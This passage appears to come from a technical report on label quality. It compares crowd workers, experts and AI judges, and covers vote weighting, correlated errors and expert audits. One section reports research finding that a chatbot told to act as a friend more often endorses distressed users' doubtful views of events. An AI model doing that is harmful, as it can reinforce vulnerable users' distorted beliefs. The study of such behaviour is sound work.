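Sheng and his co-authors then set the cost of an item at three times the cost of a label. With raters who were right 60% of the time, five votes per item beat single labels on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other. This result matches the formula, by which five votes are about 1.7 times as good per dollar. They also tried keeping a weighted copy of the item for each label it had received, instead of only the majority's answer. This did at least as well as majority voting when raters were 60% accurate but had no advantage at 80%.

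### Estimating each rater's skill

A majority vote gives the best and worst raters equal influence. If three raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best rater alone. Weighting votes by skill would help, but the company may have no reference labels for measuring skill.

Dawid and Skene published a solution in 1979, for combining several clinicians' judgements of the same patients. It uses the overlap between raters:

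1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers, separately for each kind of item. In a safety task, one rater might mark 95% of unsafe answers "unsafe" but also 40% of safe ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer. This rater says "safe" for 60% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe ones, so that label multiplies the odds of "safe" by 12. The label "unsafe" multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by only about 2.4.
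4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities in place of the majority votes, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Weighting votes by each rater's estimated accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses answer A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for A. The other two votes each divide those odds by 1.5, which leaves 4 to 1 for A. The method estimates accuracy from agreement among raters, so it can go badly wrong when they share a misconception.

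### How many votes a mixed crowd needs

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, worked out how much such weighting can save. In their model, each rater has their own probability p of being right, and all items are equally hard. They measure the crowd's quality by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over all raters. For each rater, (2p − 1)² is the same as (1 − 2η)², with η = 1 − p.

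To bring the chance of a wrong final answer below ε, the number of votes per item has to grow as

(1/q) × ln(1/ε).

No method can achieve a slower growth in votes than this for the least favourable crowd of a given quality, and their method achieves this rate. Majority voting can need a number of votes proportional to (1/q²) × ln(1/ε).

Suppose one rater in ten is always right and the others guess. If p is a rater's chance of being right, the average of 2p − 1 is 0.1. The number of votes needed for majority voting depends on the square of that average, 0.01. For a method that finds the good raters, it depends on the average of the squares, 0.1. Majority voting therefore needs roughly ten times as many votes, ignoring constant factors. If every rater were equally skilled, the two numbers would be equal and weighting raters by skill would bring no such gain.

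Their method gives raters random batches of items, then alternates between estimating answers and estimating reliability, much as Dawid and Skene's does. It weighs a rater's vote on one item by that rater's performance on the others, and it doesn't depend on a good starting guess. But each rater must label enough items for the method to estimate their skill, and with too little overlap it does no better than a majority vote. In a test with 28 online workers and 50 colour comparisons, it began to beat majority voting at about eight votes per item, although theory had predicted about five.

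Karger and colleagues proved that if raters are anonymous and never return, using early answers to decide where to send the next batch can't improve how fast the number of labels needed grows in the worst case. A developer with regular contractors isn't bound by that limit, because it can send more work to the best of them.

### Paying for overlap only once

Heinecke and Reyzin use this idea in crowdsourced PAC learning, a method for finding a crowd's best raters. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee that Angluin and Laird proved.) Only the small test set needs several votes per item. Each item in the main job gets one label from a good rater, so the average rater's noise factor doesn't apply there.

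Suppose the main job needs the equivalent of 10,000 error-free labels and, as in the earlier example, the crowd's average error rate is 40% and its best members' is 10%. Random raters would have to supply 250,000 labels, and the best raters about 15,600. The company could find the best raters by having 131 raters label the same 200 items, which takes 26,200 labels. A majority of 131 such votes is right about 99% of the time, so the company could score each rater against the majority's answers. Finding the best raters and having them do the main job would take about 42,000 labels in total, instead of 250,000. For a job a tenth of the size, this approach would take about 27,800 labels, more than the 25,000 needed from random raters.

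Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, estimate rater quality with only one label per item. The Dawid–Skene method fails in this setting because each item's majority label is the rater's own, so every rater appears perfect. Their method instead trains a model on the raw labels, compares each rater's labels with the model's predictions, and retrains with more weight on labels from raters who agree with the model more often. This works if each rater labels many items and the model doesn't memorise their mistakes. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

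For labels with two options, they proved that one label per item is the best use of a fixed budget when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. That threshold comes from comparing guarantees for their method, and in their experiments one label per item was also best at much lower accuracy. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a fifth of the simulated raters were always right and the rest guessed, so only 28% of labels were correct. One label per photograph still gave the best model with their method, but five worked better than one with the standard Dawid–Skene approach. The best number of labels per item therefore depends on how the company trains its model as well as on its raters.

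Another experiment used real crowd labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers marked the objects they saw. With a total of 35,000 labelling passes, one pass per photograph again worked better than several. A separate comparison used all the passes, about nine per photograph. Training on majority votes scored 0.433 on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, the paper's own method scored 0.451, and training on the reference labels scored 0.512. Majority voting over about nine passes did not fully correct the workers' errors, which suggests that workers shared some of them.

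### More votes for some items than others

When the set of items is fixed, the votes still have to be divided among them. *BUOCA* (Sameki, Lai and colleagues, 2019) starts with a pilot in which both experts and several crowd workers label every item. The share of workers who match the experts on an item estimates the probability that a worker labels it correctly. Each item begins with one vote, and the algorithm repeatedly adds two votes to the item where they would most improve the accuracy of the majority vote.

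If votes are independent and each is correct with probability p, taking the majority of three votes instead of a single vote raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The gain is 7.2 percentage points at p = 0.9, 9.6 at 0.8, 8.4 at 0.7 and 2.5 at 0.55. Extra votes therefore help most on moderately difficult items. Each further pair of votes on the same item adds less, and the researchers proved that their step-by-step method is therefore optimal when votes are independent.

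New items have no expert labels, so a second program learns to predict from an item's features whether it needs one, three, five or seven votes. For tweets about American presidential candidates, the features included signs of sarcasm such as quotation marks, capital letters and "lol". On 1,000 new tweets, the system used 3,561 votes and matched the experts 77% of the time. Five votes per tweet, or 5,000 in total, matched the experts 78% of the time, and three per tweet, or 3,000 in total, matched them 72% of the time.

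Lai, Ishwar and Betke (2026) extend the approach in *Budget-Optimized Crowdworker Allocation* with a probabilistic way of combining votes. Their method still sets the number of votes from an item's difficulty alone, without a record of each worker's past performance. It outperformed a commercial optimiser at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the test used a machine learning system in place of workers, so the result may not hold for people.

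A company without a pilot can use the votes it already has to decide which items get more, but choosing the items with the most divided votes is a mistake. Sheng and colleagues found that this puts most of the budget into a few items and never rechecks a unanimous error. When raters are right 60% of the time, a 3–0 vote is wrong 23% of the time. Sheng and colleagues got better results by combining two estimates of uncertainty, one from the number of votes on each side and one from the disagreement among ten models. Average accuracy over the 12 data sets was 79.5% with this method, compared with 73.7% when votes were spread evenly.

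These methods improve labels on items the company already has. If new items are free, two more votes on an item with p = 0.7 add the equivalent of about 0.16 error-free labels, while one vote on each of two new items of that kind adds 0.32. Extra votes can still be worthwhile if the model is failing on a particular kind of item.

Extra votes can be poor value for the hardest items. If raters are right 55% of the time, a majority needs about 163 votes to be right 90% of the time. At $0.50 each, those votes cost more than $80, against $15 for one expert label that is right 95% of the time. If raters are right less than half the time, each added pair of votes makes the majority less accurate, and the company needs expert labels to identify those items.

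## How closely do crowd ratings match expert ratings?

All of these calculations start from an error rate, which a company has to measure. The company usually does this by having non-experts and experts label the same items and comparing their labels. Agreement ranges from almost perfect to none.

### Tasks that only need careful reading

For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues posted five language tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where members of the public do small jobs for small sums. Workers scored the emotions in news headlines, scored how similar two words are, decided whether one sentence follows from another, put pairs of events in order, and picked the meaning of "president" in a passage. Each item received ten labels from workers and already had expert labels.

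In the headline task, six experts had scored 100 headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for overall tone. Snow and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. For the six emotions, a single expert's scores correlated at 0.58 on average with the mean of the other five experts' scores, and a single non-expert's at 0.42. The researchers then averaged non-experts' scores to find the smallest group that did as well as a single expert.

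| Score | One expert | Average of ten non-experts | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Overall tone | 0.76 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | more than 10 |

Across all seven scores, four non-experts matched one expert. On the fear score, the rate of improvement suggests that about 15 would have been enough. The 7,000 labels cost $2.00, which is 3,500 labels per dollar, or 875 "expert-equivalent" labels per dollar at four non-expert labels each. Nobody could buy labels at that price today, but the four-to-one ratio doesn't depend on pay. On this task, crowd labels would be the better buy whenever an expert label costs more than four times as much as a crowd label.

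Crowd labels did even better as training data. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the scores from the words in a headline. For five of the seven scores, the program predicted better when trained on one non-expert label per headline than when trained on one expert's labels. They suggest that a program trained on one expert learns that person's bias, whereas several people contributed to each set of crowd labels. But both versions predicted poorly, with an average correlation of 0.14 when trained on crowd labels and 0.12 when trained on an expert's.

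The crowd also did well on the other tasks. Ten workers voting together ordered events correctly 94% of the time. On whether one sentence follows from another, they matched the reference label 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items. On the meaning of the word "president", they disagreed with the reference label on only one of 177 passages. In that passage, the reference label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers rejected that meaning.

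These tasks suited crowd workers. Snow and colleagues chose tasks they expected non-experts could learn, and allowed only multiple-choice answers or numbers within a fixed range. They also simplified the event task from fourteen possible relations between events to two, "before" and "after". Workers needed only a good command of English and the information on the screen. Mistakes on such tasks come largely from carelessness and personal quirks, and tend to cancel out when several raters' answers are combined.

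Crowds still do well on some tasks of this kind. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, German speakers labelled posts, and an expert then relabelled 120 of them without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of those 120 posts, and on 96.3% of the ones where the crowd was unanimous.

### Translation

Judging a translation is harder, because a fluent sentence can misstate the original. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) studied translations from a 2020 competition between translation programs. They chose ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, including some by people. Professional translators marked the errors in each passage and graded their severity. The penalty was usually five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

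The researchers also asked crowd workers and a separate group of professionals for simple ratings from 0 to 6. The table shows how closely each ranking of the translations matched the one from marked errors. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, calculated from the published results.

| Source of the ranking | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| The competition's own ratings | 0.43 | −0.05 |
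| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Professional translators, 0–6 scale | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two groups that used the 0–6 scale differed mainly in expertise. The professionals also gave three ratings per passage to the crowd's one, but each average covers well over a thousand passages. For Chinese to English, the crowd's ranking was very different from the professionals'. The crowd ranked one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked both above every machine translation. For English to German, the crowd's ranking nearly matched the professionals', but the crowd found a much smaller gap between the best human translation (5.31) and the best machine translation (5.11) than the professionals did (5.16 and 3.95).

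Professionals produced almost the same ranking whether they used the simple scale or marked errors, so expertise mattered more than format here. But the two methods' scores for individual passages correlated only moderately, at about 0.5. This weaker correlation matters for training, which uses labels on individual items rather than averages over a thousand of them.

A crowd can evidently outperform more qualified raters if it follows a better procedure. The competition's English-to-German raters were researchers and translators, but their ranking matched the marked errors less well than the crowd's did. They supplied fewer than one usable rating for every two passages, and they rated different documents for different programs.

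An earlier dispute had the same mixture of causes. In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, that their program translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Toral, Castilho and colleagues rechecked the claim in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers without translation qualifications. All five ranked the same human and machine translations, with the neighbouring sentences in view.

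The professionals preferred the human translation by a clear margin. The non-experts' preference for it was about a third as large, too small to rule out chance. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Five raters provide only weak evidence about experts in general, but the findings fit the later results.

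Microsoft's test had two problems besides its choice of raters. Half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English, which made them easier for a machine to translate. On those sentences, Toral and colleagues found no significant difference between the program and the human translator. The original raters also saw each sentence in isolation, so they couldn't catch mistakes that are apparent only from the surrounding text.

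### Summaries, and a crowd that agrees with itself

*SummEval* (2020), a collection of 1,600 news summaries, shows that raters can disagree with experts without being careless. Sixteen programs each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowd's was close to zero.

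In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had an AI judge score the same summaries. Averaged over the four criteria, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd's, so the judge would seem useful or worthless depending on which group it was tested against. The crowd workers weren't answering at random, though, since one worker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

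To find out what the workers were responding to, Narayanan measured how much of the variation in each panel's scores depended on the program that wrote the summary and how much on the article. The program explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance alone would produce. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, against about 6% by chance. The workers may have been rating how clear or interesting the article was. Their scores did not help choose between the programs, which was the purpose of collecting them.

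More workers would have helped little, because the average of five workers' ratings was already fairly stable. Even with an unlimited number of similar workers, the correlation with the experts' ratings would have risen to only about 0.08 on relevance, the criterion where it was highest. In the headline task, by contrast, each added worker brought the average closer to the experts'.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that crowd workers gave much the same score on all four criteria, whereas experts distinguished between the criteria. Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between the workers' overall scores and the experts', so even if the workers were rating overall quality, their ratings didn't closely match the experts'.

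The crowd workers were not necessarily bad at the job. They were native English speakers who had passed a screening test and earned $12 an hour on average. Both panels had the same instructions, but the crowd rated the summaries once and the experts rated them twice. In the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round, when they could see each other's scores.

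### What lay people miss in emotional support

Some chatbot behaviour is hard to notice even for people who have been told to look for it. For example, if a user complains that a selfish friend cancelled dinner, a chatbot can comfort the user without agreeing that the friend is selfish. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call such agreement "endorsement" and worry that it can reinforce a distressed person's view of events. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts, with and without an instruction to act as a friend or a therapist. When told to act as a friend, the model endorsed the user's view more often and offered other interpretations less often than when told to act as a therapist.

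Two raters with clinical training then checked 60 of the answers, and 94 members of the public rated the same 60 and 30 more, with about three people per answer. Both clinical raters had marked endorsement in 30 places. A majority of the lay raters found it in 18 of them (60%), though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Where the clinical raters had seen no endorsement, the lay raters agreed in 86% of cases.

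The lay raters also found the "friend" and the "therapist" about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Preference pairs from these raters would probably do little to discourage endorsement. Asking the raters directly about endorsement would help, but by this measure they would still miss two cases in five.

### AI judges as the cheap source

A developer that can't afford experts can choose between crowd workers and an AI judge. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the two as raters of whether chatbots help users stay in control of their own decisions, for example by correcting misinformation or asking what an unclear request means. In the study, 468 online workers rated 900 answers, with about five workers rating each answer. The AI judge's agreement with the workers' average score, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.583, compared with 0.320 for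 an individual worker's agreement with the average of the others.

The judge therefore predicted the crowd's average better than a typical crowd member did. This doesn't prove that its scores were right, and Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowd workers are not a source of ground truth on the subject. When the researchers examined cases where the judge and the crowd differed, they tended to side with the judge. They had written the scoring rules, so they knew what the rules meant but were not neutral.

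Chi and colleagues made a more informative comparison with experts by measuring how well two AI judges and the lay raters matched the average of the two clinical raters. They used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

| | Comforting the user | Offering another view | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| AI judge (Claude Sonnet 5) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
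| Average of the lay raters | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One clinical rater against the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

One AI judge was closer to the clinical raters than several lay people together. Other fields show a similar pattern. Freitag and colleagues found that most automatic scoring programs of 2020 matched the professionals' ranking of translations better than the competition's human ratings did. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models with 165 crowd workers at sorting texts by written rules. The models agreed with other human annotators about as much as those annotators agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with them consistently less.

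AI judges can also fail badly, sometimes for trivial reasons. Haldar and colleagues tested two on the SummEval summaries. Both came much closer to the experts than the crowd did on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency their agreement with the experts was worse than chance. The experts gave 86% of the summaries full marks, while the judges gave low scores, possibly because the summaries were all in lower case and the judges had instructions to mark down formatting problems.

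In specialist subjects, an AI judge may agree with experts less often than they agree with each other. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that an AI judge agreed with dietitians' preferences 64% of the time, while dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For mental health specialists, the figures were 60% and 72%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a current judge would probably do better.

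On this evidence, AI judges are usually a better cheap source of ratings for written answers than crowds are. Crowd labels cost far more, so they would have to be much more accurate to be worth buying, but in most of these comparisons they were less accurate. The main reservation is that AI judges may share blind spots with the models that wrote the answers, as Chi and colleagues point out.

### Experts disagree too

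The two clinical raters' agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40, about the same as the agreement between their average and the lay average. Professional translators in Freitag and colleagues' study also differed in how severely they rated. For Chinese to English, the strictest rater gave an average penalty of 6.27 points and the most lenient gave 3.50, although the raters had a similar mix of work.

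Legal experts also disagree when grading. In *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exam questions, three of them graded 50 answers from 0 to 10, and their grades differed by almost two points on average. The researchers then tested whether a group of AI judges could replace one of the experts. For each expert, they checked whether the AI grade or the expert's grade was closer to the average of the other two experts' grades. The AI grade was closer more often in all three cases, and in one case it was closer on 36 of the 50 answers.

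Experts don't always agree with themselves either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had experts score business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size, then score some of them again about three months later. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests a small sample. Lin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between their experts is legitimate, since people can reasonably apply different standards to a business idea. If they are right, a second expert's opinion helps show the range of professional views, and averaging the two opinions can hide that range.

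Expertise may not be the right qualification for judging matters of taste. A chatbot's users are the best judges of whether they find its jokes funny or its tone pleasant, and an expert who disagrees isn't correcting an error. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study were entitled to find the "friend" helpful, but clinical training helped with the separate question of whether its answers endorsed a doubtful view of events. A developer may need labels from both groups on the same answer, with a different question for each.

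### Expertise or working conditions?

Experts in these studies often had advantages besides knowledge. The SummEval experts had a second round of rating, and Freitag and colleagues' professionals could mark errors one by one. None of the studies gave crowd workers and experts the same pay, time, training and chance to revise, so each comparison reflects how the labels were collected as well as who supplied them.

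Changing the question can make a crowd more useful. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) tested replacing a general opinion of a summary with many small questions about its content. Workers checked whether particular pieces of information appeared in the summary, and their combined answers gave its score. The correlation with scores from an expert method rose as workers checked more pieces, and levelled off at about 32 per topic. This works because checking for a stated fact again takes only careful reading. Legal arguments and diagnoses seem harder to split up in the same way, since someone has to know what to check for.

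A company can separate the two causes with a small trial. Both groups would rate the same items under the same time limit, with half of each group getting the simple instructions and half the detailed ones. If the detailed instructions close most of the gap, the company should pay for better instructions and more time before it pays for experts.

### From agreement to an error rate

Agreement rates can make a rater look better or worse than it is. For fluency in the SummEval summaries, a program that always answered "5" would have matched the experts 86% of the time. One of Haldar and colleagues' judges matched them only 13% of the time, but it tended to rank the better summaries above the worse ones. That judge would be more useful than the program for labeling preference pairs, where only the order counts.

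Disagreement isn't the same as error either, because the expert may be the one who is wrong. If a label has two options and the errors of the two sources are random and independent, their agreement rate A and error rates η₁ and η₂ obey

2A − 1 = (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂).

In the hate speech study, A was 0.883. The crowd's majority was therefore wrong 11.7% of the time if the expert was always right, but only about 2% of the time if the expert was wrong 10% of the time.

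The same formula turns agreement rates into an exchange rate, if the experts are equally accurate:

exchange rate = ((2 × agreement between experts − 1) / (2 × agreement of the cheap source with experts − 1))².

For the dietitians and the AI judge, this is (0.50 / 0.28)², or about 3.2. For the mental health specialists, it is about 4.8. Both are far below the earlier cost ratio of about 1,700, so on these figures a company should buy no expert labels.

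That conclusion again depends on the judge and the specialists making independent errors. If both tend to prefer confident answers, for example, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. To detect this shared bias, a company needs evidence from outside both groups, such as whether patients who followed the advice got better.

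## When can no number of non-expert labels replace an expert?

Every exchange rate so far has been finite, so a company can replace an expert by buying enough cheap labels, provided that raters are right more often than wrong on every item. If most raters make the same mistake about an item, each further vote makes the wrong answer look more certain, and the company needs an expert however cheap the votes are.

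### When most raters are wrong about an item

Suppose raters vote independently, and each is right 90% of the time on easy items, which make up 80% of the total, and 30% of the time on hard ones. A single vote is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. With unlimited votes, the majority is right on every easy item and wrong on every hard one, so its accuracy is 80%. One label from a specialist who is right 95% of the time is more accurate than the majority of any number of these raters.

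| Votes per item | Majority right on easy items | Majority right on hard items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97% | 22% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99% | 16% | 82.6% |
| 7 | nearly 100% | 13% | 82.3% |
| 21 | nearly 100% | 3% | 80.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Five votes do best here. Beyond that, the losses on hard items outweigh the gains on easy ones. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived the best number for mixtures like this one. If α is the share of easy items, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a right vote on easy and hard items, it is about

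2 ln(α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))) / ln(p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))),

which comes to 4.9 in the example. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how many times to ask a language model the same question before taking its most common answer. On high school physics questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose and then fell as they added answers, because the extra answers helped on easy questions and hurt on difficult ones.

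Putting each label on a new item, which was the better plan when errors were random, doesn't get round the limit. A model trained on such labels learns what raters usually say about each kind of item, so with unlimited data it would copy their usual mistake on the hard 20%. (Massart noise excludes this case by assuming that every error rate is below one half.)

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why real groups rarely meet both conditions. Voters who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes aren't independent. Their votes may be independent if we consider only cases with the same evidence, but in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and most voters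 are wrong. The accuracy of a very large majority is therefore the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half of any cases in which it favours neither side. A rater's evidence includes the answer being rated, and a fluent wrong answer is misleading evidence.

### What correlated votes are worth

Shared error also appears as a correlation between raters. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. If one rater's error has variance v, the average error of n raters has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent raters would need only

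n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people to get the variance that low. With a correlation of 0.2, ten raters count as 3.6 and a hundred count as 4.8. No number of them counts as more than 1/ρ, or five.

The mixture of easy and hard items produces a correlation of this kind even though the raters never confer. If one rater gets an item wrong, the item is probably hard, so the next rater is more likely to get it wrong too. The correlation is 0.34, which keeps the effective number of raters below three, however many there are. Three independent raters who were each right 78% of the time would reach 87.6% accuracy by majority vote, but this crowd never gets above 82.6%. The effective number describes how much an average varies, but as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, it doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

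They measured the correlation for ten AI judges, made from five open models with two styles of instructions each. On 1,133 preference pairs with trusted labels, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a 400-pair subset, but their errors were more correlated, at 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Together they counted as 1.4 independent judges.

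In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on unanimously. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On three other data sets, the best judge was more accurate than the majority vote.

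Other tests gave similar results. The best of ten three-model juries in *SLMJury* (2026) gained 0.06 percentage points over the best single model, and a five-judge majority in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) gained nothing. But a company needs reference labels from experts to pick the best judge.

Using judges from several developers doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs of judges each came from two different companies. Asking one model repeatedly is worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models, so a jury of any size counted as barely more than one judge. It also found a way to predict a jury's accuracy, which gives each item its own probability of a correct vote and uses ρ to set how widely those probabilities vary. These predictions were always within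 0.02 of the measured accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 0.08 or 0.09.

Weighting the votes helped little. In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% on the main data set, below a plain majority vote. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting on any data set, even when it could use the reference labels.

Adding weaker but different judges can help, though not reliably. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier models, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority was right on 91.5% of general preference pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. On safety pairs, the mixed group did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

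People may share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But the reference labels in that study were the majority votes of 100 crowd workers, so any mistake that most people make was treated as correct. The estimate therefore leaves out the items on which a company would need an expert.

### The budget above which experts win

Shared error does the most obvious damage when a company wants to know how good a model is. Suppose it wants to estimate the share of a model's answers that are acceptable. Non-experts overlook some bad answers, so their average would be too high by an amount b, the *bias*, however many labels the company bought. Experts have no bias but cost more. If a label has variance v from either source, the expected squared errors of the two estimates are

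cheap labels: v × c/B + b²

expert labels: v × d/B,

where B is the budget and c and d are the prices of a cheap and an expert label, as before. A bigger budget shrinks every term except b². Setting the two errors equal gives the break-even budget:

B = v(d − c)/b².

For yes-or-no labels, v is at most 0.25. If experts charge $20, non-experts charge $1 and the bias is 5 percentage points, the break-even budget is 0.25 × 19 / 0.0025 = $1,900. The next table shows the typical error for budgets below and above this amount.

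| Budget | Expert labels | Typical error | Cheap labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 20 | 11.2 points | 400 | 5.6 points |
| $1,900 | 95 | 5.1 points | 1,900 | 5.1 points |
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 20,000 | 5.0 points |

The break-even budget depends heavily on the bias and hardly at all on the price of the cheap label. Halving the bias quadruples the break-even budget, while making the cheap label free would raise it only to $2,000. At the earlier prices of $15 and $0.50, a company with $30,000 to spend on one such score should buy expert labels if the bias is more than about 1.1 points. Non-experts judging specialist work are unlikely to have a bias smaller than that unless they happen to reject as many good answers as they accept bad ones.

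### Sizing an expert audit

More cheap labels can't reveal the bias, because they share it. An *expert audit* can. The company draws a random sample of cheaply labelled items and has experts label them again without seeing the cheap labels. To estimate an error rate η to within a margin m, 95 times in 100, it needs about

1.96² × η(1 − η)/m²

items. For an error rate of 20% and a margin of 5 points, that is 246 items, or $3,690 at $15 each. A margin of 2.5 points takes four times as many. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate and sample size, asks for 738 items at the 5-point margin. That is the safer number if the company has no idea what error rate to expect.

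Majority voting would correct a 20% error rate caused by random slips, but not one caused by a shared misconception. To tell these apart, the company should collect several cheap votes on each audited item and see how often the majority is wrong. In the earlier crowd, single votes are wrong 22% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would be wrong on about 18 of the 246 items. Because of the hard items, it is wrong on about 43. Chance would rarely move the count by more than about eight, so the audit would expose the shared error, for about $500 in extra votes.

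The five raters would agree unanimously on about half of the 246 items. If their errors were independent, almost none of those unanimous verdicts would be wrong, but this crowd would get about eight wrong. A company that audited only the items on which its raters disagreed would miss all of these errors.

Experts can make some mistakes and still serve this purpose. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their reference labels at random, the estimated correlation between judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. The audit doesn't have to be enormous either, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items.

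An audit of 246 items is less precise about any one kind of item than about the whole set. If a fifth of the items are hard, the audit includes about 49 of them, and an error rate of 70% on those has a margin of error of 13 points. That is still precise enough to show that most raters are wrong on the hard items. But the company must be able to recognise those items in advance, for example because they all concern drug interactions. If it can, it should audit more of them.

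### Medical labels and the cases nobody checks

Medicine has long saved specialists' time through *adjudication*, in which less senior graders label everything and a specialist settles their disagreements. Researchers use it to test AI systems that screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two trained optometrists graded eye photographs independently, and a senior retina specialist decided the cases on which they disagreed.

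Adjudication works well for errors that only one grader makes. It can't correct a photograph that both graders mislabel in the same way, because the specialist sees only the cases where they disagree. In the crowd from the earlier example, two raters disagree on 23% of items, and a perfect specialist would settle all of those. They agree on a wrong label for another 10.6%, more than twice the 4.8% that independent errors would produce. Experienced optometrists surely do much better than this crowd, but the proportions could be similar. The remedy is to send the specialist a random sample of the agreed cases as well.

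The same weakness can make an AI system look more accurate than it is. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with 13 graders from a national screening programme, some of them general ophthalmologists and others nurses or technicians. Retinal specialists set the reference grades, but if an image was not adjudicated and the algorithm and the regional grader agreed on its severity, the researchers used the agreed grade. If both made the same mistake on such an image, it would count as correct for both.

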